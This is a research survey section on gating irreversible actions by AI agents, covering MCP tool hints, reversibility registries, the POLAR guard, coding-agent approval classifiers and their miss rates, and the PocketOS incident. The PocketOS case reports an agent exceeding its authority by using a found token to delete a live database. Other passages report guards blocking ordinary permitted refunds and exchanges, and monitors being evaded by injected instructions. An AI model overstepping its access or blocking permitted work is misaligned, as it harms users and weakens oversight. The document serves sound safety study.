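The last step addresses the old difficulty of choosing the weight, since λ rises after a violation and falls after a safe action. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss converges to at most α if the default is always safe and the overseers score every other action differently from it. They tested the system on text adventure games with labelled ethical violations, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. In one game, the results over ten runs of 100 steps were:

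| Setting | Steps with violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations without reducing the reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. In a second test, on a coding agent, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed close to the target.

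The scores reflect whatever the overseers were told to look for, which here was harm, dishonesty and similar faults, so they no longer measure what an action puts out of reach. An overseer could instead estimate how many future tasks a call would rule out, but the experiments included no such overseer. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, the system also penalises an action that every overseer considers better than the default.

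Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. With a target of 5 per cent, their update rule raises λ by 0.95η after a full violation and lowers it by 0.05η after each safe action, so 19 safe actions cancel out one violation. After several hundred harmless calls, an agent will therefore face a low penalty for a call that deletes the database.

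## Labels declared in advance by tool makers and registries

An impact measure requires a calculation for every call. Labeling each tool before the agent starts takes less computation. The tool's maker can supply the label, or a third party can keep a registry of labels for tools from many makers.

### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools mentioned earlier, a program called a server lists the tools it offers. The harness passes the model's calls to that server. Since March 2025, makers have been able to attach four optional true/false hints to each tool:

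| Hint | Meaning if true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

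The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only.

A hint is a claim by whoever wrote the server. The Model Context Protocol blog post of March 2026 points out that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use information it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the contributors agreed that harnesses must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and that each harness decides how much weight to give them. Ignoring an untrusted server's hints reduces safety very little, because each hint already defaults to the most cautious value. But most harnesses trust any server the user has installed, so the rule probably excludes few hints.

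The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, keeps this rule. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints since the previous version, and the protocol's official Python library has the same four hints with the same defaults. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. An interest group for the protocol is discussing six proposals about hints, and whether a hint should be able to change from one call to the next, but it can only make recommendations.

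### Why no combination of hints means "compensable"

Suppose one tool books flights that the traveller can cancel for a €100 fee, and another books flights with no refunds. Neither tool is read-only. Both add a reservation without overwriting anything, make a second booking if the agent repeats the call, and deal with an outside company. Their correct hints are therefore identical, so no rule can determine from the hints alone that a call to the first tool is compensable and a call to the second is not.

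"Destructive" does not mean "irreversible". A tool that sends email only adds messages, so its maker could correctly mark it as non-destructive, even though nobody can take back what an email discloses. Overwriting a file is destructive, but it is reversible if the storage service keeps old versions.

Waghmare and Sufi translate the hints into their five classes as follows:

- A read-only tool is R0, no effect.
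- Any other open-world tool is R4, irreversible.
- A closed-world tool that is not destructive is R1, restorable.
- A closed-world tool that is destructive is R3, hard to recover.

No combination leads to R2, compensable. A tool without hints comes out as irreversible because of the defaults.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) covers more generally what a tool would have to disclose for software to recover from a failed task. It lists eight kinds of failure and the capability needed to rule out each one. The hints partly cover one of the eight, the duplicated effect, because they can indicate that repeating a call is safe. But no hint indicates whether a tool accepts a request number, the safeguard against duplicates described earlier.

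In one of the eight failures, an agent pays an invoice, the connection drops, and the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. If it requests a refund without checking, it may receive money for a payment it never made. A usable "compensable" label would therefore have to state the cost and the deadline, name the compensating call, and provide a way to check whether the original call took effect. A maker can put all this in the tool's written description, but each maker will do it differently, so a harness would have to interpret every description separately.

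### How many tools have hints

Trofimov and Novikov also surveyed how makers use the hints. They contacted all 9,234 remotely hosted servers in a July 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry. Of these, 4,838 returned tools, 98,291 in total. One publisher supplied 45 per cent of the tools, all with the four hints filled in, so the table also gives the shares without that publisher.

| Tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
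|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A hint that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The destructive hint appears on 65.8 per cent of the tools, but most of those are also marked read-only, and the hint has no meaning for a tool that only reads. At most 47.2 per cent of the tools lack a read-only mark, and at least 27 per cent of that group have a destructive hint. The rest of the group fall back on the default, so a harness that follows the specification has to treat them as destructive.

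Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 servers that users install on their own computers and tried to start each one once. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 per cent had no hints, compared with 41.5 per cent in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. The random sample better represents what makers publish, but the hand-picked set may be closer to what people use. The random sample also left out 53 servers that needed credentials, which probably include many that control valuable accounts.

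Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints at all. A missing hint therefore reflects the maker's habits more than the tool itself. Neither study checked whether the hints were correct.

### The audit of confirmation before destructive calls

A destructive hint protects a user only if some software acts on it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined whether anyone asks a person before a destructive call, using the source code of both servers and harnesses. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They then sorted the destructive tools in a sample of 1,000 server projects into five tiers:

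| Tier | What the server does before the tool runs | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive hint | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool has a destructive hint | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user through the harness, but runs the tool anyway if the harness can't relay the question | 0.2% |
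| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90 per cent of destructive tools (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 95 per cent) are in T0 or T1, so their servers have no confirmation step. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43 to 88 per cent for T0 alone. In T2, the usual safeguard is an argument such as `confirm=true`, which flags the danger to the model but does not involve a human.

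The tiers depend on first deciding which tools are destructive, which proved harder than choosing the tier. Two language models independently labelled 366 tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on the tier for 95 per cent of the tools but on destructiveness for only 89 per cent. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same tier for 58 of them. On destructiveness, they agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labelled an action destructive, such as renaming a project, and the people judged it reversible or harmless.

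The coding instructions may explain some of this. The models were instructed to look for verbs such as "deletes" and "overwrites", which were described as effects that are hard to undo. Renaming a project overwrites its name, but anyone who knows the old name can restore it. A confirmation step is also visible in the code, but whether an effect can be undone often depends on things outside the code.

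Yao and colleagues estimate that removing such actions would cut the number of destructive tools by about 12 per cent. The human check was much weaker at finding destructive tools that the models had wrongly labelled as non-destructive, because it included only 12 tools with that label.

Few harnesses use the hints. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source harnesses (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents). Of these, 32 run ordinary MCP calls without asking for approval, and in 39 a destructive hint makes no difference. The two exceptions are Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which decides from the hints, and Qwen Code, which uses a language model to decide.

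Some tool makers leave out confirmation because they expect the harness to provide it. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for dropping a database asks the user to confirm, but goes ahead if the harness cannot relay the question. Cline and LibreChat, two popular applications, neither relay such questions nor ask for approval themselves, so in either one the tool would drop the database without asking anyone.

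Yao and colleagues also estimate what would happen if harnesses followed MCP's defaults and asked for user approval before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the tool runs without enforced human approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 per cent. Users would also be interrupted more often. Among tools that an initial search had flagged but the coders judged non-destructive, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent.

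The remaining 5.4 per cent come from tools that the audit classes as destructive but their makers marked as safe. This is the closest the audit comes to counting wrong hints. Some of these hints may still be correct, because a tool for sending messages is destructive under the audit's definition but only additive under MCP's.

### A registry with rules for arguments and sessions

Waghmare and Sufi's registry gives each tool a class and a written reason. For each call, their classifier works as follows:

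1. It looks up the tool in the registry and starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect.
2. It compares the arguments with the tool's rules in order, and the first rule that matches sets the class. If no rule matches, the starting class stands.
3. If the tool is not in the registry, the classifier uses the hints, provided that the operator trusts the server. Otherwise it treats the call as irreversible.
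4. It takes account of what the agent has already done in the session. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out becomes irreversible, unless every destination is on the operator's approved list.

The gate then asks a person about calls in R2, R3 or R4, and leaves calls in R0 and R1 to the harness's ordinary permissions.

The session rule addresses a problem that labels on individual tools cannot. Suppose an agent reads a list of customers and then fetches a web page. Fetching a page normally changes nothing, but the agent could send a customer's details to the site's owner by putting them in the page's address. The same fetch is harmless if the agent has read nothing private. The rule is crude because it treats all data as potentially private.

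The researchers ran 738 checks of the argument rules, and the classifier gave the expected class every time. They had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows its rules.

### Comparing the registry with the hints and a reviewer

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and all the entries they evaluated are still drafts. They found usable hints for 481 of the tools and compared the class from the hints with the class in the registry:

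| Registry class | Tools in registry | Tools with usable hints | Same class from hints | Higher class from hints | Lower class from hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 303 | 280 | 23 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 28 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 39 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 98 | 73 | 0 | 25 |

The hints and the registry give different classes for 118 of the 481 tools, or about a quarter. Most of the matches are for tools that change nothing. For the 178 tools in the other four classes, the hints match the registry's class only 47 per cent of the time.

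Of the 118 differences, 81 come from the rule that translates every open-world tool that isn't read-only as irreversible, and 13 come from the lack of a compensable class. A different translation rule would change the number of differences even if the hints stayed the same.

The differences matter most when they change whether the gate requires a person's approval. A gate based on the hints would let through 20 tools that need approval under the registry, including ten that their makers marked read-only but the registry lists as irreversible. It would also require approval for 41 tools that the registry would let through.

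Sufi then reviewed 150 of the registry's tools and classified 148 of them. Sufi's rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. For most of the tools, an AI model proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches.

Agreement varied by class. Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but on only one of the 31 restorable tools. Sufi placed the other 30 in classes that require approval. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have observed a change and who has to carry out the recovery. These are two of the three conditions for exact undo described earlier, so it makes sense that agreement was lowest in the restorable class.

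The overall match rate of 51 per cent understates agreement across the registry because the sample included every tool from the two smallest classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives about 74 per cent.

Neither comparison measures accuracy, because neither checks the labels against known correct answers. If the hints and the registry agree on three-quarters of tools, the registry might always be right and the hints right three-quarters of the time, or the reverse. Both could also be wrong where they agree. The review adds little independent evidence, since the reviewer co-authored the study and saw the AI's suggestions first. Measuring accuracy would require calling the tools and attempting the recovery, as the researchers did with six tools for Git and SQLite. That test showed that the "restorable" label for Git's commit tool needs a condition.

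### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how a gate based on these classes would perform by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In 1,209 benign runs, the agent had an ordinary task. In the other 949, the agent read material containing an attacker's instructions, planted as part of the benchmark. The researchers counted how often each policy would have required approval for the recorded calls.

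The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link it to a particular action in 29 of them. The table shows how many of those 29 actions each policy would have held for approval.

| Policy | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
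| Treat every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session-aware gate caught 29 attack actions, 11 more than the read/write rule, with only nine more approval requests. The whole gain depends on treating web visits as a way for data to leave. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18, the same as the read/write rule. Session tracking itself contributed little, since treating every web visit as irreversible caught the same 29 actions with only seven more requests.

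Treating web visits this way is reasonable, because a web request can send data out. But the list of approved destinations was empty in the replay. An operator who added destinations to it would get fewer approval requests, but might let some attacks through.

All 11 extra catches came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. On the benign Slack tasks, approval requests rose 38 per cent, from 34 to 47. The overall increase was tiny because 96 per cent of the read/write rule's requests came from customer-service tasks for airlines, retailers and telecoms companies, where both policies triggered requests equally often. For an agent that uses the web heavily, the increase would probably be closer to the Slack figure.

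Nobody approved or refused anything in the replay, so it can't show how many attacks a person would have stopped. It also provides little evidence about the registry's labels, because the benchmarks used their own tools and the researchers assigned classes to those separately.

Either policy would interrupt most work. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request under the session-aware gate, and 118 under the read/write rule. With web visits treated as ordinary reads, the five classes saved only four requests out of 1,895 compared with asking about every write.

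One reason is that the replay required approval for every compensable call. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme also lets an operator approve a budget for such calls in advance. An agent could then, for example, make any booking with a cancellation fee below €50 without asking. The replay set no budget, so it did not test the policy that makes most use of the "compensable" class.

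## Judging a call at run time by search or by a model

Labels that tool makers and registries declare in advance can't reflect the cancellation fee on a particular flight or the backup settings of a particular database. A harness that judges each call just before running it can look up these facts. It can search for a series of calls that would undo the proposed one, or ask a language model whether to let the call through. Without either check, avoiding a harmful call depends on the acting agent noticing the danger itself.

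### Searching for an undo path

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, takes the first approach. For each domain, such as an airline's booking system, a human curator writes down how each tool's effects can be undone. Each of these relations has a weight w, between 0 and 1, for the curator's confidence in it. Compensations also have a loss weight l, which can be the cancellation fee as a fraction of the price.

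| Relation | Example | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the change | Setting and unsetting a flag | w |
| The change can be reversed while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates, at a loss | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w(1 − l) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
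| The call has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

Before a call that changes data, POLAR works as follows:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the log of calls already made, so an error in the model's own account of events does not affect the result.
2. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first, looking for a relation that could undo each one in the current state.
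3. It scores each undo step and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. If it finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call and substitutes a fixed refusal.

Suppose an agent proposes to book a €400 flight, and the curator has recorded with a confidence of 0.95 that a cancellation compensates for a booking. If the cancellation fee is €40, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If the fee is €100, the score is 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 and POLAR blocks it. The highest fee that passes is about €63. If the agent also proposes to email the customer a certificate, that step scores 0, so the two calls together score 0 whatever the cancellation fee is.

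The single score doesn't distinguish uncertainty from financial loss. A free cancellation that the curator is 85 per cent sure about scores the same as a certain one that loses 15 per cent of the price, but the first should prompt a check of the airline's rules and the second a question to the customer about the cost. Using the weakest step also ignores how losses add up. Ten bookings with €40 cancellation fees would pass together, although cancelling them all costs €400, while one booking with a €100 fee fails. The compensation relation also has no field for a deadline, although most compensations have one.

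POLAR also never tries out the undo sequence it finds. If the curator recorded that cancelling compensates for booking but forgot that booking also notifies a third party, POLAR would approve the call without accounting for the notification.

### Task reward and near-blanket refusal

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks they also used to test their adaptation of SagaLLM. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The table shows each model's mean task reward (from 0 to 1) without a guard and with POLAR.

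| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

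With POLAR, reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on the airline tasks, while gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. POLAR mostly helped the weaker models and hurt the two that did best on airline tasks without it. All six models are small or old by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how POLAR would affect a leading model.

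A plausible cause of the retail losses is that POLAR refused returns, exchanges and order cancellations, which are among the most common requests from a shop's customers. It refused them because the curator had recorded them as effects outside the system. It blocked gpt-oss-120B's calls to the returns tool 150 times and to the exchange tool 103 times. On the airline tasks, POLAR most often blocked changes to a reservation's flights, because it found no complete undo sequence, even though the paper's guide for curators uses the flight-change tool as its example of a compensable tool.

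A further experiment casts doubt on whether the search caused the airline gains. Kang and colleagues reran Qwen3-8B with some types of relation removed. Reward rose by 0.080 with the full set of relations and by 0.087 with only exact inverses. But the airline rules contain no exact inverses, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. The version limited to exact inverses therefore refused nearly every call that would have changed anything. Refusing can raise a weak agent's score because the correct outcome in some tasks is to leave the booking alone.

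As with the adaptation of SagaLLM, task reward doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented, and it falls when the guard blocks a refund the customer wanted. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls in the main experiment, and nobody labelled them as harmful or authorised. A better test would label the proposed calls first, count how many harmful and harmless ones each guard stops, and run the undo sequences to see whether they work.

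### Asking a model, and emulating the call

The simplest alternative is to ask another model. Kang and colleagues print the prompt for a critic that receives the tool's name and arguments and must reply with one word, REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE. Any other reply blocks the call. This needs no hand-written relations, so it works with any tool. But the critic has no information about the current state, such as whether a storage bucket keeps old versions. The prompt also counts compensable actions as reversible, so booking a flight with a €100 cancellation fee and deleting a file with a perfect backup should get the same answer.

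That prompt comes from an earlier version of the project. The critic in the published comparison was adapted from InferAct (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a method that checks whether an action matches what the user intended. The critic called GPT-4o mini twice for each proposed change and also gave it the conversation so far. POLAR earned more reward than the critic with all six models on the airline tasks, but the critic did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and domain in retail and telecoms. Compared with no guard, the critic raised reward in 9 of all 18 combinations. The critic's model is old and the adaptation is not a validated copy of InferAct, so the comparison doesn't settle whether search is better than asking a model.

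ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to predict an action's consequences in more detail. It uses a language model to simulate tools in a sandbox, so that developers can find an agent's risky behaviour before deployment without damaging anything. However, the model has to guess any details missing from its input. For example, it may describe a deletion as recoverable because databases usually have backups, even if the real database has none.

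*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) presents BLACKSWAN, a method that checks the real environment instead. Before each call that changes something, the model predicts the intended effect and lists specific ways the call could be wrong. It tests each one against earlier observations or with more read-only calls, and makes the call only if none of these suspected errors holds up. On difficult tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, this raised the success rate over the strongest alternative by 14.9 percentage points when the model reasoned at length first, and by 25.2 points when it did not. The method tests whether a call is correct, not whether it can be undone, but the same procedure could check whether a storage bucket has versioning turned on before an overwrite. Neither the one-word critic nor an emulator can do that.

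### Error rates of the classifiers in coding agents

Several companies now use a model to approve or block their coding agents' calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code runs file reads and edits inside the project without this check, partly because version control makes the edits easy to review. Most other calls, including shell commands, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about the calls the first flagged.

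The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent, or malicious text on a web page it has read, from persuading the classifier to approve a call, but it also removes evidence. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's ID or made it up.

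*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Most calls run inside a sandbox that limits what they can change, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative 10,000 calls, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The coding tool Cursor has a reviewer that can open files before it decides, because a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does.

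| System and test | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% of real cases, 1.8% of synthetic data leaks |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 17% of real cases, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks |
| Claude Code, later tests | Not published | 11% of planted commands, 7% of synthetic attacks |
| Codex | 0.9% of calls that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
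| Cursor | Not published | Not published |

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases at Anthropic in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The synthetic tests are larger, but their results depend on how obvious their writers made the danger. The Codex figure for harmless calls rests on the generous assumption that every call users approved was harmless. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the calls it reviews, but they don't give error rates. They also looked for cases where repeated runs gave different verdicts, such as six approvals and four blocks, and treated them as signs of an unclear policy.

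These classifiers decide whether to block a call based on how dangerous it is and whether the user asked for it, and none of them assigns a reversibility class. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten branch history, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. This suggests that the models detect destructive commands better than they judge consent, although the evidence comes only from one company's own product.

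People catch far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Developers guarding their own data might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. But ordinary Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of prompts, so a gate's approval requests may protect them very little.

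Performance also depends heavily on how ambiguous the cases are. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not. The system let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permission, a miss rate of 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions of the types it reviews. Real work presumably contains fewer ambiguous cases, so neither 17 nor 81 per cent is a general miss rate.

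Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the state. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code. These details can change the reversibility class of an otherwise identical command.

### How rarity affects accuracy

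A classifier's usefulness also depends on how often agents make irreversible calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and used Claude to classify them. Claude labelled 0.8 per cent as irreversible, a typical example being an email sent to a customer.

Claude judged each call separately, and the researchers couldn't reliably link calls into sessions, so the labels couldn't reflect combinations such as switching off versioning in one call and overwriting a file in the next. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a customer had backups or whether some calls were only tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files hundreds of times, so the share of whole tasks that include an irreversible step is probably much higher than 0.8 per cent. If an agent makes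 200 calls a day and each has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, there is an 80 per cent chance of at least one irreversible call that day.

Suppose a classifier labels 95 per cent of irreversible calls correctly (its sensitivity) and 95 per cent of all other calls correctly (its specificity). In a million calls, 8,000 are irreversible and 992,000 are not. The results are:

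- Irreversible calls caught: 0.95 × 8,000 = 7,600
- Irreversible calls missed: 0.05 × 8,000 = 400
- False alarms: 0.05 × 992,000 = 49,600

Only 7,600 of the 57,200 alarms, or about 13 per cent, are correct. A person who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would spend 413 hours on the false ones. With so many false alarms, the reviewer becomes likely to approve calls carelessly, as described earlier.

For rare events, reducing false alarms therefore matters more than catching the last few cases. Claude Code's published error rates illustrate this, although they measure unwanted dangerous actions, not irreversible ones. At the first stage's error rates, the million calls would produce 84,320 false alarms, and only 8 per cent of all alarms would be correct. With both stages, false alarms would fall to 3,968 and 63 per cent of alarms would be correct, but missed calls would rise from 528 to 1,360.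 Whether that is a good trade depends on what the missed calls do, since one of them might delete a company's database.

The same arithmetic applies to the 0.8 per cent figure, because a classifier produced it. Let p be the true share of irreversible calls, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The measured share is then

m = sp + f(1 − p)

If p is 0.8 per cent, s is 95 per cent and f is just 1 per cent, the measured share is 0.76 + 0.99 = 1.75 per cent, more than double the true one. With f at 1 per cent, the study would have reported about 1 per cent even if no call had been irreversible. Claude's false-positive rate must therefore have been lower than that, but it may still have been high enough to distort the result. Solving for p gives

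p = (m − f) / (s − f)

If the measured share, m, is 0.8 per cent, a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent and a sensitivity of 95 per cent imply a true share of 0.32 per cent. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a sensitivity of 50 per cent imply 1.4 per cent. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the random error from sampling nearly a million calls is already about 0.02 percentage points. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the sampled calls. The 0.8 per cent figure is good evidence that irreversible calls are a small minority, but not of their exact share.

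### Whether the acting agent checks first

The acting agent has more information than any outside classifier, because it has read the tools' results and can look up more. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use this information to recognise when they should not act. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, the agent should go ahead in one version but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as conflicting evidence or a broken tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so it can't score well by always acting or always refusing.

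The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. Some agents recognised the problem only after acting. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel first, then find no suitable seat and report that it couldn't rebook. Half of the tasks were only requests for information, so the score covers much more than irreversible calls. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

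Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, focused on irreversible calls and included newer models, the newest being Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match the name. The agent should not cancel either until it knows which one the user means. The researchers varied how much the search tool revealed. The table shows how often agents acted anyway, averaged over 16 tasks of this type.

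| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The earlier agents often ignored the count, although most could report it correctly when asked. The newest models always looked up the second record and then held back, but when the search gave no sign of one, they acted nearly every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If an agent reads the same information whether one record matches or two, it is equally likely to act before asking in both cases, and a more cautious agent would ask more often in both. The proof also applies to reversibility. If no available call reveals whether a database has a backup, no model can be more careful with the databases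 that lack one.

An instruction to act only on what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate from 54 to 9 per cent when the tool returned a count. It also made most of them less likely to act when only one record matched and acting was right.

In a smaller test with 13 of the earlier agents, the researchers made the action reversible by adding a restore tool and telling the agents about it. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. This could be sensible if they also told the user about the second record in time to reverse the action, but of the 12 agents that acted when the tool returned a count, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs. The restore tool made agents less careful in this test, and it can't protect users who don't know they need it.

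### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion took nine seconds and happened as follows:

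1. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.
2. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
3. It sent Railway's programming interface a single request to delete the volume. The interface did not ask for confirmation.
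4. The volume held the live database, not just test data.

Crane then asked the agent to explain. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked whether the volume was shared nor read Railway's documentation. A model's later explanation is not a reliable record of what produced an action, but this one fits the facts. It also suggests that the main mistake was about what the volume contained, rather than whether the command was destructive. "Delete volume" is plainly destructive, and the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. A one-word critic could have correctly answered IRREVERSIBLE and blocked the call, but an agent that assumes it is deleting disposable test data has little reason to act on that answer.

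PocketOS and Railway describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both were lost, and that the most recent backup he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that backup and began reconstructing later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

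Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer was back "with all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. The deletion had also hidden the ordinary backups from the customer, which made them look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane confirmed the recovery after a message from Railway's chief executive.

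The deletion therefore looked irreversible to PocketOS, but Railway could recover the data. In the terms used earlier, reversal was impossible for this principal, and Waghmare and Sufi would call the deletion hard to recover. POLAR would have scored the call 0 and blocked it if its relations had been written from what PocketOS knew. Blocking it would have been right, because recovering the data did not undo the harm done in the meantime. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

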